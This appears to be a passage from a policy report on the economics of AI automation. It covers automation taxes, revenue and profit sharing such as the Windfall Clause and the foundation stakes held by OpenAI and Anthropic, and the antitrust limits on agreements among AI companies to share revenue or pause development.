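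If one company breaks the pledge, the others can punish it by automating as well, which reduces the spending it depends on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas object that automation is largely irreversible, so punishment can't undo a breach, but this punishment doesn't need to undo it. Irreversibility matters more if the defector wins customers it can keep, or if the others act on a false alarm and can't easily return to the agreement.

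### Why agreements would protect few jobs

In the example, the agreement that employers could sustain still lets them automate 35 percent of jobs. If they promised no layoffs at all, they would give up all the profit from automation. They would be no better off than under competition, however many employers there were, and worse off with two or four. A complete ban on layoffs is therefore a transfer to workers and, like revenue sharing, would need an outside penalty.

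Even the weaker agreement works only if nearly all employers in the market join. Suppose ten of 1,000 companies agree to maximize their joint profit. They would consider only the lost spending that affects them, 1 percent of the total, and would reduce their automation rate by about a third of a percentage point, from just under 70 percent. The ten might well keep their promise, but the effect on workers would be barely noticeable.

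Companies would also have trouble telling who had broken the pledge. If one of 100 companies secretly moved from the joint rate to the competitive one, each rival would lose sales worth only 0.12 percent of its original wage bill, which ordinary changes in demand would hide. Layoff announcements wouldn't reliably identify the company either. Fortune (2026) reports that profitable companies often say they are streamlining or removing layers of management, so an employer could present a cut made possible by AI as an ordinary reorganization.

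The assumption that workers spend half their income in one market overstates how much companies would gain from the agreement. A bank's former employees spend most of their money on housing, food and other things that banks don't sell, much as Ford's workers spent most of theirs on things other than Fords. If the share is 5 percent instead of 50, the joint rate rises to 66.5 percent and the competitive rate can't go above 70. With very many companies, the lower share cuts the profit they could protect by cooperating from 6.1 percent of the wage bill to 0.06 percent. The other losses fall on businesses outside the agreement.

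Employment promises have worked better where they covered the main competitors and someone could enforce them. Marty Manley, a former union organizer, gives examples in an essay for the think tank American Compass. The United Auto Workers got American carmakers to retrain displaced workers and limit layoffs at some plants. Hollywood writers and actors restricted how studios could use AI to write scripts or copy an actor's likeness. But unions represent fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers, and American law lets them bargain with only one company at a time. A unionized company may fear that any limit it accepts will help a nonunion competitor.

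Manley suggests wage boards, on which employers, workers and the state set rules for an entire industry. A revised European directive will require some employers to consult workers before decisions such as layoffs, with financial penalties if they don't. Consultation might delay a layoff or improve its terms, but the employer can still go ahead with it.

### The case for taxing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would instead charge each company for the spending it takes from its rivals. The tax on each automated job would be

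ℓ(1 − 1/*n*)

In the example, this is 17.5 cents per dollar of replaced wages with two companies, about 26 cents with four and 35 cents with very many. At 35 cents, automating a job that paid $60,000 a year would cost an extra $21,000 a year. Companies would then choose the joint rate of 35 percent without having to trust or watch one another.

A tax on profits wouldn't change how much a company automates, because the automation rate that maximizes its profit before the tax also maximizes it afterwards. A universal basic income would support people who lost their jobs, but it wouldn't change what a company saves by automating one more job. Retraining would help directly. If laid-off workers recovered 60 percent of their lost income instead of 30, the lost spending would fall from 35 cents to 20. The highest tax rate would also fall, and the joint rate would rise to 50 percent.

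Employers might oppose the tax even though it corrects a problem that hurts them. If there were very many companies, the tax would cost each one about 12 percent of its original wage bill, while less automation would raise profits before the tax by only 6 percent. Owners would gain only if the government returned more than half of the revenue to companies, or if workers who received it spent enough in the same market.

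An important objection is that AI may create enough new jobs to replace all the lost income, in which case the right tax on automation would be zero. If the new jobs paid more than the old ones, companies would automate too slowly, and the government should subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. That is a strong reason to help those workers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because other people may fill the new jobs and spend what they earn.

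Lower prices could also make people better off even as wages fall. In the basic model, automation doesn't increase output, so it affects customers' spending only through lost wages. In the version with more productive AI, prices fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare leaves out the benefit of lower prices, and they don't claim that better AI makes society worse off overall. A tax set too high would deny people some of these cheaper goods.

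The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. If they spent half, the competitive rate with four companies would fall from 61 percent to 56, which is still far above the joint rate of 35 percent. With very many companies, the competitive rate would stay close to 70 percent. The model also leaves out the central bank, which might respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates.

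Collecting the tax would be difficult too. A government can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals can't, but it would still have to decide which jobs AI had replaced. A startup that relied on AI from the beginning would have no layoffs to count, and might undercut older companies that paid the tax. Companies could also move the work abroad unless governments coordinated or taxed imports.

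So far the case for the tax rests on theory. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that there have been too few layoffs for them to expect a clear effect, and that new jobs may keep the effect small. Evidence for it would be profits falling across an industry as its companies replaced workers. If profits rose instead, lost spending would probably not be the main problem, though workers might still need help.

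### How expensive AI could hurt displaced workers again

A higher price for AI would discourage automation much as a tax would. In the example with very many companies, raising the price from 30 cents to 65 would cut the automation rate from 70 percent to 35. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* why a powerful AI company that charges more may still fail to protect jobs and may leave displaced workers even worse off.

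In the paper's main model, a foreign company sells AI to businesses in one part of the economy. A business that adopts it still needs some skilled workers but no unskilled ones. The displaced workers look for jobs in the rest of the economy, where the extra competition pushes down their wages. If the AI company then raises its price, the businesses that use AI pass the cost on to their customers, including the displaced workers.

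The price increase doesn't bring back the old jobs, because each business adopts AI either completely or not at all. As long as AI remains the cheaper choice, a somewhat higher price changes only what customers pay. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, companies instead automate one job at a time, so any price increase saves some jobs. The effect of a higher AI price on employment depends partly on which description is closer to how businesses use AI.

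Suppose a displaced worker's weekly pay falls from $1,000 to $800, and the worker spends half of it on goods that businesses now make with AI. If competition among AI companies lowers the price of those goods by 30 percent, $800 buys about as much as $956 did before. If a monopolist charges so much for AI that the goods become only 5 percent cheaper, $800 buys about as much as $821 did before. The wage is the same in both cases, but the worker loses about 4 percent of real income in the first and 18 percent in the second. Athey and Scott Morton call the combination of displacement and high prices "double harm".

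The AI company can charge for each use and also charge a fixed fee for access. A usage fee raises the cost of each product. An access fee makes it more expensive to run a business at all, so fewer businesses survive and customers have less choice. To keep businesses from going back to human workers, the AI company must keep its usage fee *p* within the limit

*p* ≤ *m*(*F*/(*F* + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − *h*

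Suppose a product costs a business $10 a unit to make without AI, and each unit still needs $2 of skilled labor with AI. With no access fee, the AI company can charge a usage fee of up to $8 a unit. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $6, the company can add an access fee of up to 56 percent of the business's other fixed costs before the business stops using AI. This percentage assumes that σ, which measures how readily customers switch between products, is 3. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees.

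This limit falls when the displaced workers' wages fall, because going back to human labor becomes cheaper. If *m* falls from $10 to $9, the highest usage fee falls from $8 to $7. Training that raised these workers' wages in other jobs would help them, but it would also let a monopolist charge more for AI.

In some versions of the model, higher AI prices don't hurt displaced workers. If the businesses that hire them need skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price can release skilled workers to those businesses and raise unskilled wages. The model also assumes that AI profits go abroad, which fits a country that imports AI better than it fits the United States. Athey and Scott Morton think the assumption may still be a useful approximation where the profits go to a few owners and don't circulate widely at home.

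If a frontier firm met an implicit bargain by using rent, the extra profit from keeping its prices high, to pay for retraining, displaced workers would bear part of the cost whenever they bought something made with AI. Competition from open-weight models would lower those prices but also leave the firm with less money for retraining.

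## Sharing AI revenue with the public

Frontier firms could also give the public money directly, whether or not AI has taken anyone's job. They could give a share of their revenue, stock or profit, or share profit only when it is extremely large. Their founders could also give away their fortunes. These promises differ in who pays for them, and only some would weaken a firm against a rival that gives nothing.

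### What each form costs

In the earlier example, a frontier firm charges $10 to fix a software fault and has $1.50 of rent left after costs of $8.50, including training. Sharing 10 percent of revenue costs the firm $1, while sharing 10 percent of the profit left after training costs only 15 cents. If a better open-weight model then pushes the price down to $9, the rent falls to 50 cents. The firm then loses 40 cents on every job under the revenue share, which costs 90 cents, whereas the profit share costs 5 cents.

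A revenue share works like a sales tax. If a job costs *c* in all and the firm gives away a fraction *s* of its revenue, it breaks even when *p*(1 − *s*) = *c*, so the price it needs is

*p* = *c*/(1 − *s*)

When *s* is 10 percent, the firm has to charge about 11 percent more to cover its costs. In the example, the break-even price rises from $8.50 to $9.44. A rival that has the same costs but gives nothing can charge $9 and take the customer.

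A profit share doesn't change the price that earns a firm the most, so customers may not notice it, but it does reduce investors' returns. If investors want a new data center to earn them $1 billion a year, a firm that shares 10% of its profit has to make $1.11 billion before paying the share. Some projects will no longer be worth funding, though a rival that doesn't share its profit could still fund them.

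A gift of stock adds nothing to the cost of a job either. If the public ends up with 5 percent of the company, the other shareholders own 5 percent less of it. The stock has value even while the company loses money, because investors expect profits later, but the public then shares the risk that those profits never come. Stock also removes most of the temptation to defect, because a firm can't easily take back shares it has given to an independent owner, whereas it can stop making revenue payments in any quarter.

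| Form | Effect on prices | Who pays | Position against a rival that gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of revenue | Break-even price rises 11% | Customers if rivals pay too, otherwise mostly investors | Weaker on every sale |
| 10% of profit | Little at first | Investors | Weaker when raising money |
| Part of profit above a high threshold | None below the threshold | Investors in a hugely successful firm | Almost the same until the firm is far ahead |
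| 5% of the stock | Little | Other shareholders | Slightly weaker when raising money |
| Founders' personal pledge | None | The founders | The same |

### OpenAI's third quarter

The choice between sharing revenue and sharing profit matters even more for a firm that is losing money. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives reported figures for OpenAI and published figures for Anthropic for the third quarter of 2026. Adjusted results usually leave out stock-based pay and some other costs.

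| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | About $2.5 billion profit |
| Cost of a 10% revenue share | $1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Cost of a 10% share of adjusted profit | Nothing | About $250 million |

OpenAI would have had to pay the $1 billion with investors' money, because its sales covered less than half of its costs of about $20.9 billion. To break even on the same amount of business, it would have needed to charge 2.09 times as much as it did. The revenue share would have raised that to 2.32 times, an increase of 11 percent. In practice, many customers would have left long before prices doubled.

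How much a profit share would pay the public depends heavily on how profit is defined. Before adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, so a share of its unadjusted operating profit would also have paid nothing. OpenAI's first-quarter accounts included an even larger adjustment. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a net loss of more than $21.3 billion, of which $12.4 billion was a non-cash loss from revaluing investors' rights.

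Revenue leaves less room for dispute, but companies still count it differently. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20. A company that had promised the public 10 percent of its revenue would owe $10 under the first method and $8 under the second. Companies would need to agree on a definition of revenue before they could compare what each was giving.

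### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-developed proposal for sharing very large profits. Well before it had any prospect of such profits, an AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

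| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The bands work like income tax brackets. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next band and $240 billion on the rest, or about a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent band. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made a profit equal to about 0.06 percent of world output and would have owed nothing. The 1 percent band is mainly meant to get a company used to paying small amounts before it owes large ones.

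Directors have to act in their company's interests, which may limit how much AI revenue they can give to the public. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, usually defer to directors' business judgment but require donations to be reasonable. As a guide, they look at the limit on tax-deductible gifts, which was 10 percent of a company's taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs.

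*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version, estimates that cost for a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. Adjusted for the long wait and low odds, the cost is about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper compares the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been an absurd salary for running a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

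This defense weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. With a 20 percent chance instead of 1 percent, the same calculation would give an expected cost of about $13 billion. Directors of a company that investors already value at more than $1 trillion would have a harder time arguing that the clause costs shareholders little.

### Why a firm might sign, and why none has

A company that signs the clause early might gain goodwill and find it easier to hire. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one. They also expect governments to be less inclined to tax such a company heavily or seize it. The clause would make only the company's side of this implicit bargain a contract.

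Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that sharing the prize could make the race safer. They start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader gives up as much safety as it needs to stay ahead. Its chance of avoiding a disaster is its lead divided by *e*, capped at 1, where *e* is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

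If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 25 percent. Now suppose a clause requires the winner to donate half the prize to causes that all the firms value at 80 cents on the dollar. Losing is then less bad, because the losers also value the donations. This in effect lowers *e* to 0.44 and raises the chance of avoiding a disaster to 45 percent. If a safe win without the clause is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.41 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.23, so both firms gain from the clause.

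The result depends on the firms caring about the donations. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to them, the leader takes the same risks as before and both firms lose half their expected payoff. The choice of causes therefore affects safety as well as fairness.

Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm could lose by signing first. But any firm, including an outsider such as Moonshot, could then block it by refusing. They acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest covering a signatory's affiliates so that it couldn't hide profits in a subsidiary, but they concede that a contract can't fully stop a company determined to break it.

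Some critics would prefer a tax, which elected governments would spend. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they argue that the clause needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and that it could help people in countries with no AI companies to tax. CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause does nothing until AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. By then the company may also have a great deal of political power.

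*A windfall clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an online discussion, raises the further concern that winning would become more attractive to a chief executive who could decide where the donations went. A board could in principle prevent this, but one participant points out that many technology founders hold extra votes or have boards full of friends. The model by Bova and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that winners and losers value the donations equally.

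No AI company appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 research behind it. Competition may also keep profits too low for companies to ever owe much under the clause. The companies that Goldstein and Salib imagine, each with a profit of $100 billion, would owe nothing.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

OpenAI once had a similar limit. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The cap cost investors nothing unless the company was extraordinarily successful, which made it easier for OpenAI to raise money while promising to share.

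OpenAI replaced the profit cap with ordinary stock when it reorganized in 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent and Microsoft holds 27 percent (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*), but only the foundation appoints the company's board. In effect, the foundation traded its claim on profits above the cap for about a quarter of the company. This leaves it better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but could leave it much worse off if OpenAI makes the enormous profits the cap was designed for.

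The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is already very large on paper. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of those holdings. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI reorganized only in October of that year. By December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which cites The New York Times. To spend much more, it would probably have to sell stock, which would reduce its claim on later profits.

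### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has put 5 percent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the stake at about $74 billion on November 23, 2026, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. If it did, an investor whose $1,000 holding had grown to $1,500 would give up about $30 of the gain. This resembles one of O'Keefe and colleagues' variations on the Windfall Clause, in which a company hands over stock instead of cash as it grows. But the board isn't obliged to add anything, and Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will start spending.

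The company also matches stock that employees pledge to charity, giving up to three shares for each one pledged. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion. Other shareholders pay for the match, as they do for the fund.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote of a separate promise by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) connects the pledge to Amodei's fear that AI could create personal fortunes in the trillions and give their owners too much political influence. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the price of Anthropic's stock before it was publicly traded. A month later, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*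 (Pollard, 2026) put the pledge at $112 billion.

In its filing for the stock sale, Anthropic called the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. A founder could back out without breaking a contract, though that doesn't make the pledges insincere. A rival's founders would gain no advantage in the market by giving nothing away.

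### A stake for the government

In June 2026 President Trump suggested giving the American public a stake in the leading AI companies, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate stock to a Public Wealth Fund. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and that Anthropic was not taking part.

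Altman then suggested a version that would also cover OpenAI's rivals. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) says each leading AI company would contribute 5 percent of its equity. This would solve part of the coordination problem, because each frontier firm's closest rivals would give up the same share. Companies that didn't take part would gain little advantage, because the contribution wouldn't raise the price of using the participants' models.

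The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of a little over $180 to each American. A fund that kept the stock could pay out more over time if OpenAI became very profitable, or nothing if it failed.

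Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that companies may offer the public a stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money if it regulated the company strictly or let cheap open-weight models take its customers. The public might then get weaker protection in exchange for its stake. A government that is both a shareholder and a major customer could also put pressure on a company, and Anthropic had reason to be wary of that after its dispute with the Pentagon.

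In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei instead suggests funding long-term income support with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, and mentions universal capital accounts as another possibility. A tax would apply even to companies that refused to donate, and Congress could adjust it as profits changed.

### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills because utilities may have to build power plants and lines to serve them. Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for these increases and writes that Anthropic has pledged to do so. This is closer to paying for damage than to sharing a gain, because the company owes the money whether or not it makes a profit. A rival that leaves the cost with local households can run its models more cheaply.

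AI companies may be able to afford to cover what their data centers add to household electricity bills. If a data center added $3 a month to the bills of 500,000 households, covering the increase would cost $18 million a year, which is small next to the billions that a large data center can cost. It is harder to decide how much of an increase the data center caused, since fuel prices, storms and old equipment also raise bills. A utility regulator could settle this by setting a separate rate for data centers, which would apply to every company that built one.

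The arrangements differ greatly in how easily someone could reverse them.

| Arrangement | What binds it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's former profit cap | Terms agreed with investors | OpenAI, which replaced it in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation owns the stock and has to use it for its charitable mission | The foundation's directors, by selling it |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic has transferred the stock, but to a company it wholly owns | Probably Anthropic, depending on rules it hasn't yet published |
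| Anthropic founders' pledges | Their reputations | Each founder |
| A US public wealth fund | Nothing yet, since it is only a proposal | Any company could decline unless Congress required it to take part |
| Anthropic's electricity pledge | A public promise, plus any contracts with utilities | Anthropic, where no contract or regulation applies |

A company is most likely to break a promise it can undo if it stops needing the public's goodwill. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an extreme case in which AI and robots replace most workers. The owners of the AI and robots would no longer depend on everyone else's labor, and Carvalho thinks they would have no incentive to support a basic income. If so, it would be safer to transfer stock or pass a tax while companies still need workers, customers and political support.

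### Cheaper AI or more to share

OpenAI's third-quarter recovery came partly from what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". Such cuts also share AI's benefits. If OpenAI lowered all its prices by 10 percent on $10 billion of sales, customers would save $1 billion, as much as a 10 percent revenue share would have raised. Customers get the savings immediately, without depending on a foundation or a founder's good intentions. But most of the savings go to the biggest buyers of AI, including companies that use it to replace workers, while a public fund could help those workers.

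OpenAI can't easily cut prices and also share revenue with the public. In the first quarter it kept 39 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of providing its services, and it had to pay for research and training out of that. A 10 percent revenue share would have taken about a quarter of the 39 cents. Each price cut leaves less to share, and new entrants and falling prices across the market keep forcing more cuts.

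Stock has the same problem, because its value depends on the profits investors expect. Canelakes reports that an estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell from $156 billion to about $144 billion within days as the share price dropped. If investors came to believe that open-weight models would soon match Claude, the fund could lose most of its value even if everyone kept their promises.

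A government might therefore be tempted to shield the frontier firms from competition to protect the fund. If the fund held a 5 percent stake, that would be a bad deal for the public. If the firms raised their prices enough to earn an extra $1 billion, customers would pay about $1 billion more, and the fund's share would be worth $50 million. A charge on every seller of AI services, like the one that replaced the Bell System's hidden subsidy, could send nearly all of the extra money customers paid to the public.

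## What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

A court might stop frontier firms from sharing revenue or slowing down together, even if all of them wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It covers agreements between separate companies, so a promise that one firm can legally make alone can become illegal when its rivals agree to make it too.

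Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so American courts don't read the law literally. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, mainly those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without asking why the companies made it. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The person suing first has to show that the agreement seriously harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. The person suing can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

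Which test a court applies often decides the case, and the penalties for losing can be severe. Executives who fix prices can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Suppose a six-month pause reduced the value of a chatbot subscription by $2 a month for 50 million customers. They would have lost $600 million, so the damages would be $1.8 billion, and the customers could collect all of it from any one of the companies that agreed to the pause.

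### From acting alone to an agreed pause

The legal risk depends on how much the companies decide together and on what they decide.

| Conduct | Example | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | A company delays its own training run | Legal, because there is no agreement |
| Watching and matching | A company copies a rival's safety practice | Legal unless other evidence points to an agreement |
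| Joint lobbying | Rivals ask Congress to require safety tests | Protected |
| Sharing safety findings | Rivals report accidents and test each other's models | Rule of reason, and usually legal if they leave out prices and product plans |
| A common standard | Rivals agree on how to test for dangerous abilities | Rule of reason, with more risk if they agree to withhold models that fail |
| An agreed pause | Rivals all stop training above some level of capability | Possibly illegal per se |

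OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay carried little antitrust risk if each company made its own decision. Rivals can also legally watch and copy each other. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and the customers hadn't alleged facts that made an agreement plausible. A trigger strategy can therefore be legal if firms arrive at it only by watching each other, even if a secret deal would have had the same effect.

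Public offers to rivals are riskier. In 2004, Valassis, one of two companies that printed the coupon inserts in American newspapers, told stock analysts how it would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The FTC can act against such an invitation under a separate law even if nobody accepts it. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did has a similar form, but it was about safety and addressed governments and the public as well as rivals.

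Companies have much more freedom to act together when they lobby the government. In the 1950s, railroads ran a publicity campaign against truckers and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Supreme Court ruled in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to genuine lobbying, even when the lobbyists want to hurt a competitor. AI companies can therefore jointly ask the government to require a pause, but this protection doesn't cover an agreement among themselves to pause while they wait.

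Sharing safety findings is usually defensible too. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives examples such as companies testing each other's models, reporting near misses and pooling computing power for safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. A rival that tests an unreleased model can learn what is coming and roughly when, which would help the two companies coordinate their products.

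The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners, shows where sharing information can become illegal. In 1936 the Supreme Court let its members go on announcing their prices but struck down the rules that made them stick to those prices. AI companies might similarly be free to tell each other how they test models, but break antitrust law if they police each other's release dates.

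Companies can also use a common standard to shut out a competing product. In 1980, an American fire-safety association was considering whether to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of them in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), because people with a financial interest had taken control of the decision at a private body whose code many governments adopted as law.

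An agreement to pause raises the most serious problem. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop work on that model and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models until someone had found a fix. Felstead thinks there is little risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but a formal agreement might be illegal per se because it limits what the companies produce. Each company could instead contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its rivals from selling something.

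Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work, such as clear terms, inspections and penalties, are the ones a plaintiff could use to prove an agreement. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to keep the promise vague and unverified, which would make the promise easier to break.

President Trump's approval of the White House accord wouldn't protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and they argued that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because only Congress could grant an exemption. The accord is probably safe anyway, because it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

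### Revenue shares and job pledges

If the frontier firms agreed to add a 3 percent public charge to every bill, a court would probably call this price-fixing, even if every dollar went to charity, because the firms would have agreed on part of the price. If they agreed only to give away 3 percent of revenue, each could still set its own prices. But all their costs would rise together, and each would know that its rivals had the same reason to charge more. A court might judge this agreement under the rule of reason, and customers would point to the higher prices.

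An agreement to share profit or donate stock would be legally safer, because it wouldn't raise the cost of serving another customer. The companies could reduce the risk further by asking Congress to require all of them to make the donation.

Antitrust law also protects competition between employers for workers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. Four of the six, including Google, later paid workers $415 million. If AI companies agreed on severance pay, they would be fixing a term of employment, and workers who might have received more without the agreement could sue.

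A joint promise not to lay anyone off would favor workers, but customers might object that it kept costs and prices high. The employers' agreement to automate fewer jobs, described earlier, has a similar problem, because a court would see that rivals had agreed to limit a cheaper way of working and made more money as a result.

The legally riskiest pledge to protect jobs would be an agreement among AI companies to refuse, or charge more for, uses that replace workers, since it would directly limit what customers could buy or fix what they paid. Hollywood's limits on AI had better legal protection because they came from union bargaining, which has its own exemption from antitrust law.

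### Why safety is a weak defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with clients until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who had to compete on price would do inferior work that could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so anyone who thought competition was bad for an industry had to persuade Congress to change the law. It therefore didn't decide whether low-priced engineering was dangerous.

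Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But the engineers could have made a similar argument, since most people who cross a bridge didn't hire its engineer. A stronger argument for AI companies might be that they want to stop only when a test finds a specific danger, whereas the engineers had banned price competition on every project.

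The companies could also argue that a market sometimes needs an agreement to work at all. When the Supreme Court struck down college football's limits on televised games in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it used the rule of reason because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. AI companies might say that customers won't trust powerful models without a common safety standard. But this argument would be hard to make for a pause, since AI companies have sold models for years without one.

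Some courts have been more open to public benefits. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities once agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. The Justice Department called this price-fixing. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court said that a judge had to consider whether the agreement helped the universities admit more poor students. The court didn't abandon the rule in *Professional Engineers*, because it treated a wider choice of universities for poor students partly as a benefit to competition. A pause temporarily gives customers less choice, so it fits this reasoning poorly.

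### When rivals agree to do less

Courts have good reason to be wary of companies that cooperate for the public good. In 1953, American carmakers began working together on the pollution that caused smog. Two years later they agreed to share their patents for free, which meant that no company could get ahead by inventing a better device. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of agreeing to install pollution controls only on dates that suited all of them.

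Outsiders helped expose the delay. In 1964 the carmakers told California they couldn't install exhaust controls until the 1967 models. The state then approved four devices from independent manufacturers. The approval would have required carmakers to fit one of these devices to their 1966 models. The carmakers then announced they could have their own controls ready for 1966. They settled the federal case in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed not to restrain competition over pollution controls.

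The European Commission found a similar agreement among the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Between 2009 and 2014, they discussed how to clean diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and gave each other confidence that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development, without any agreement on prices or market shares.

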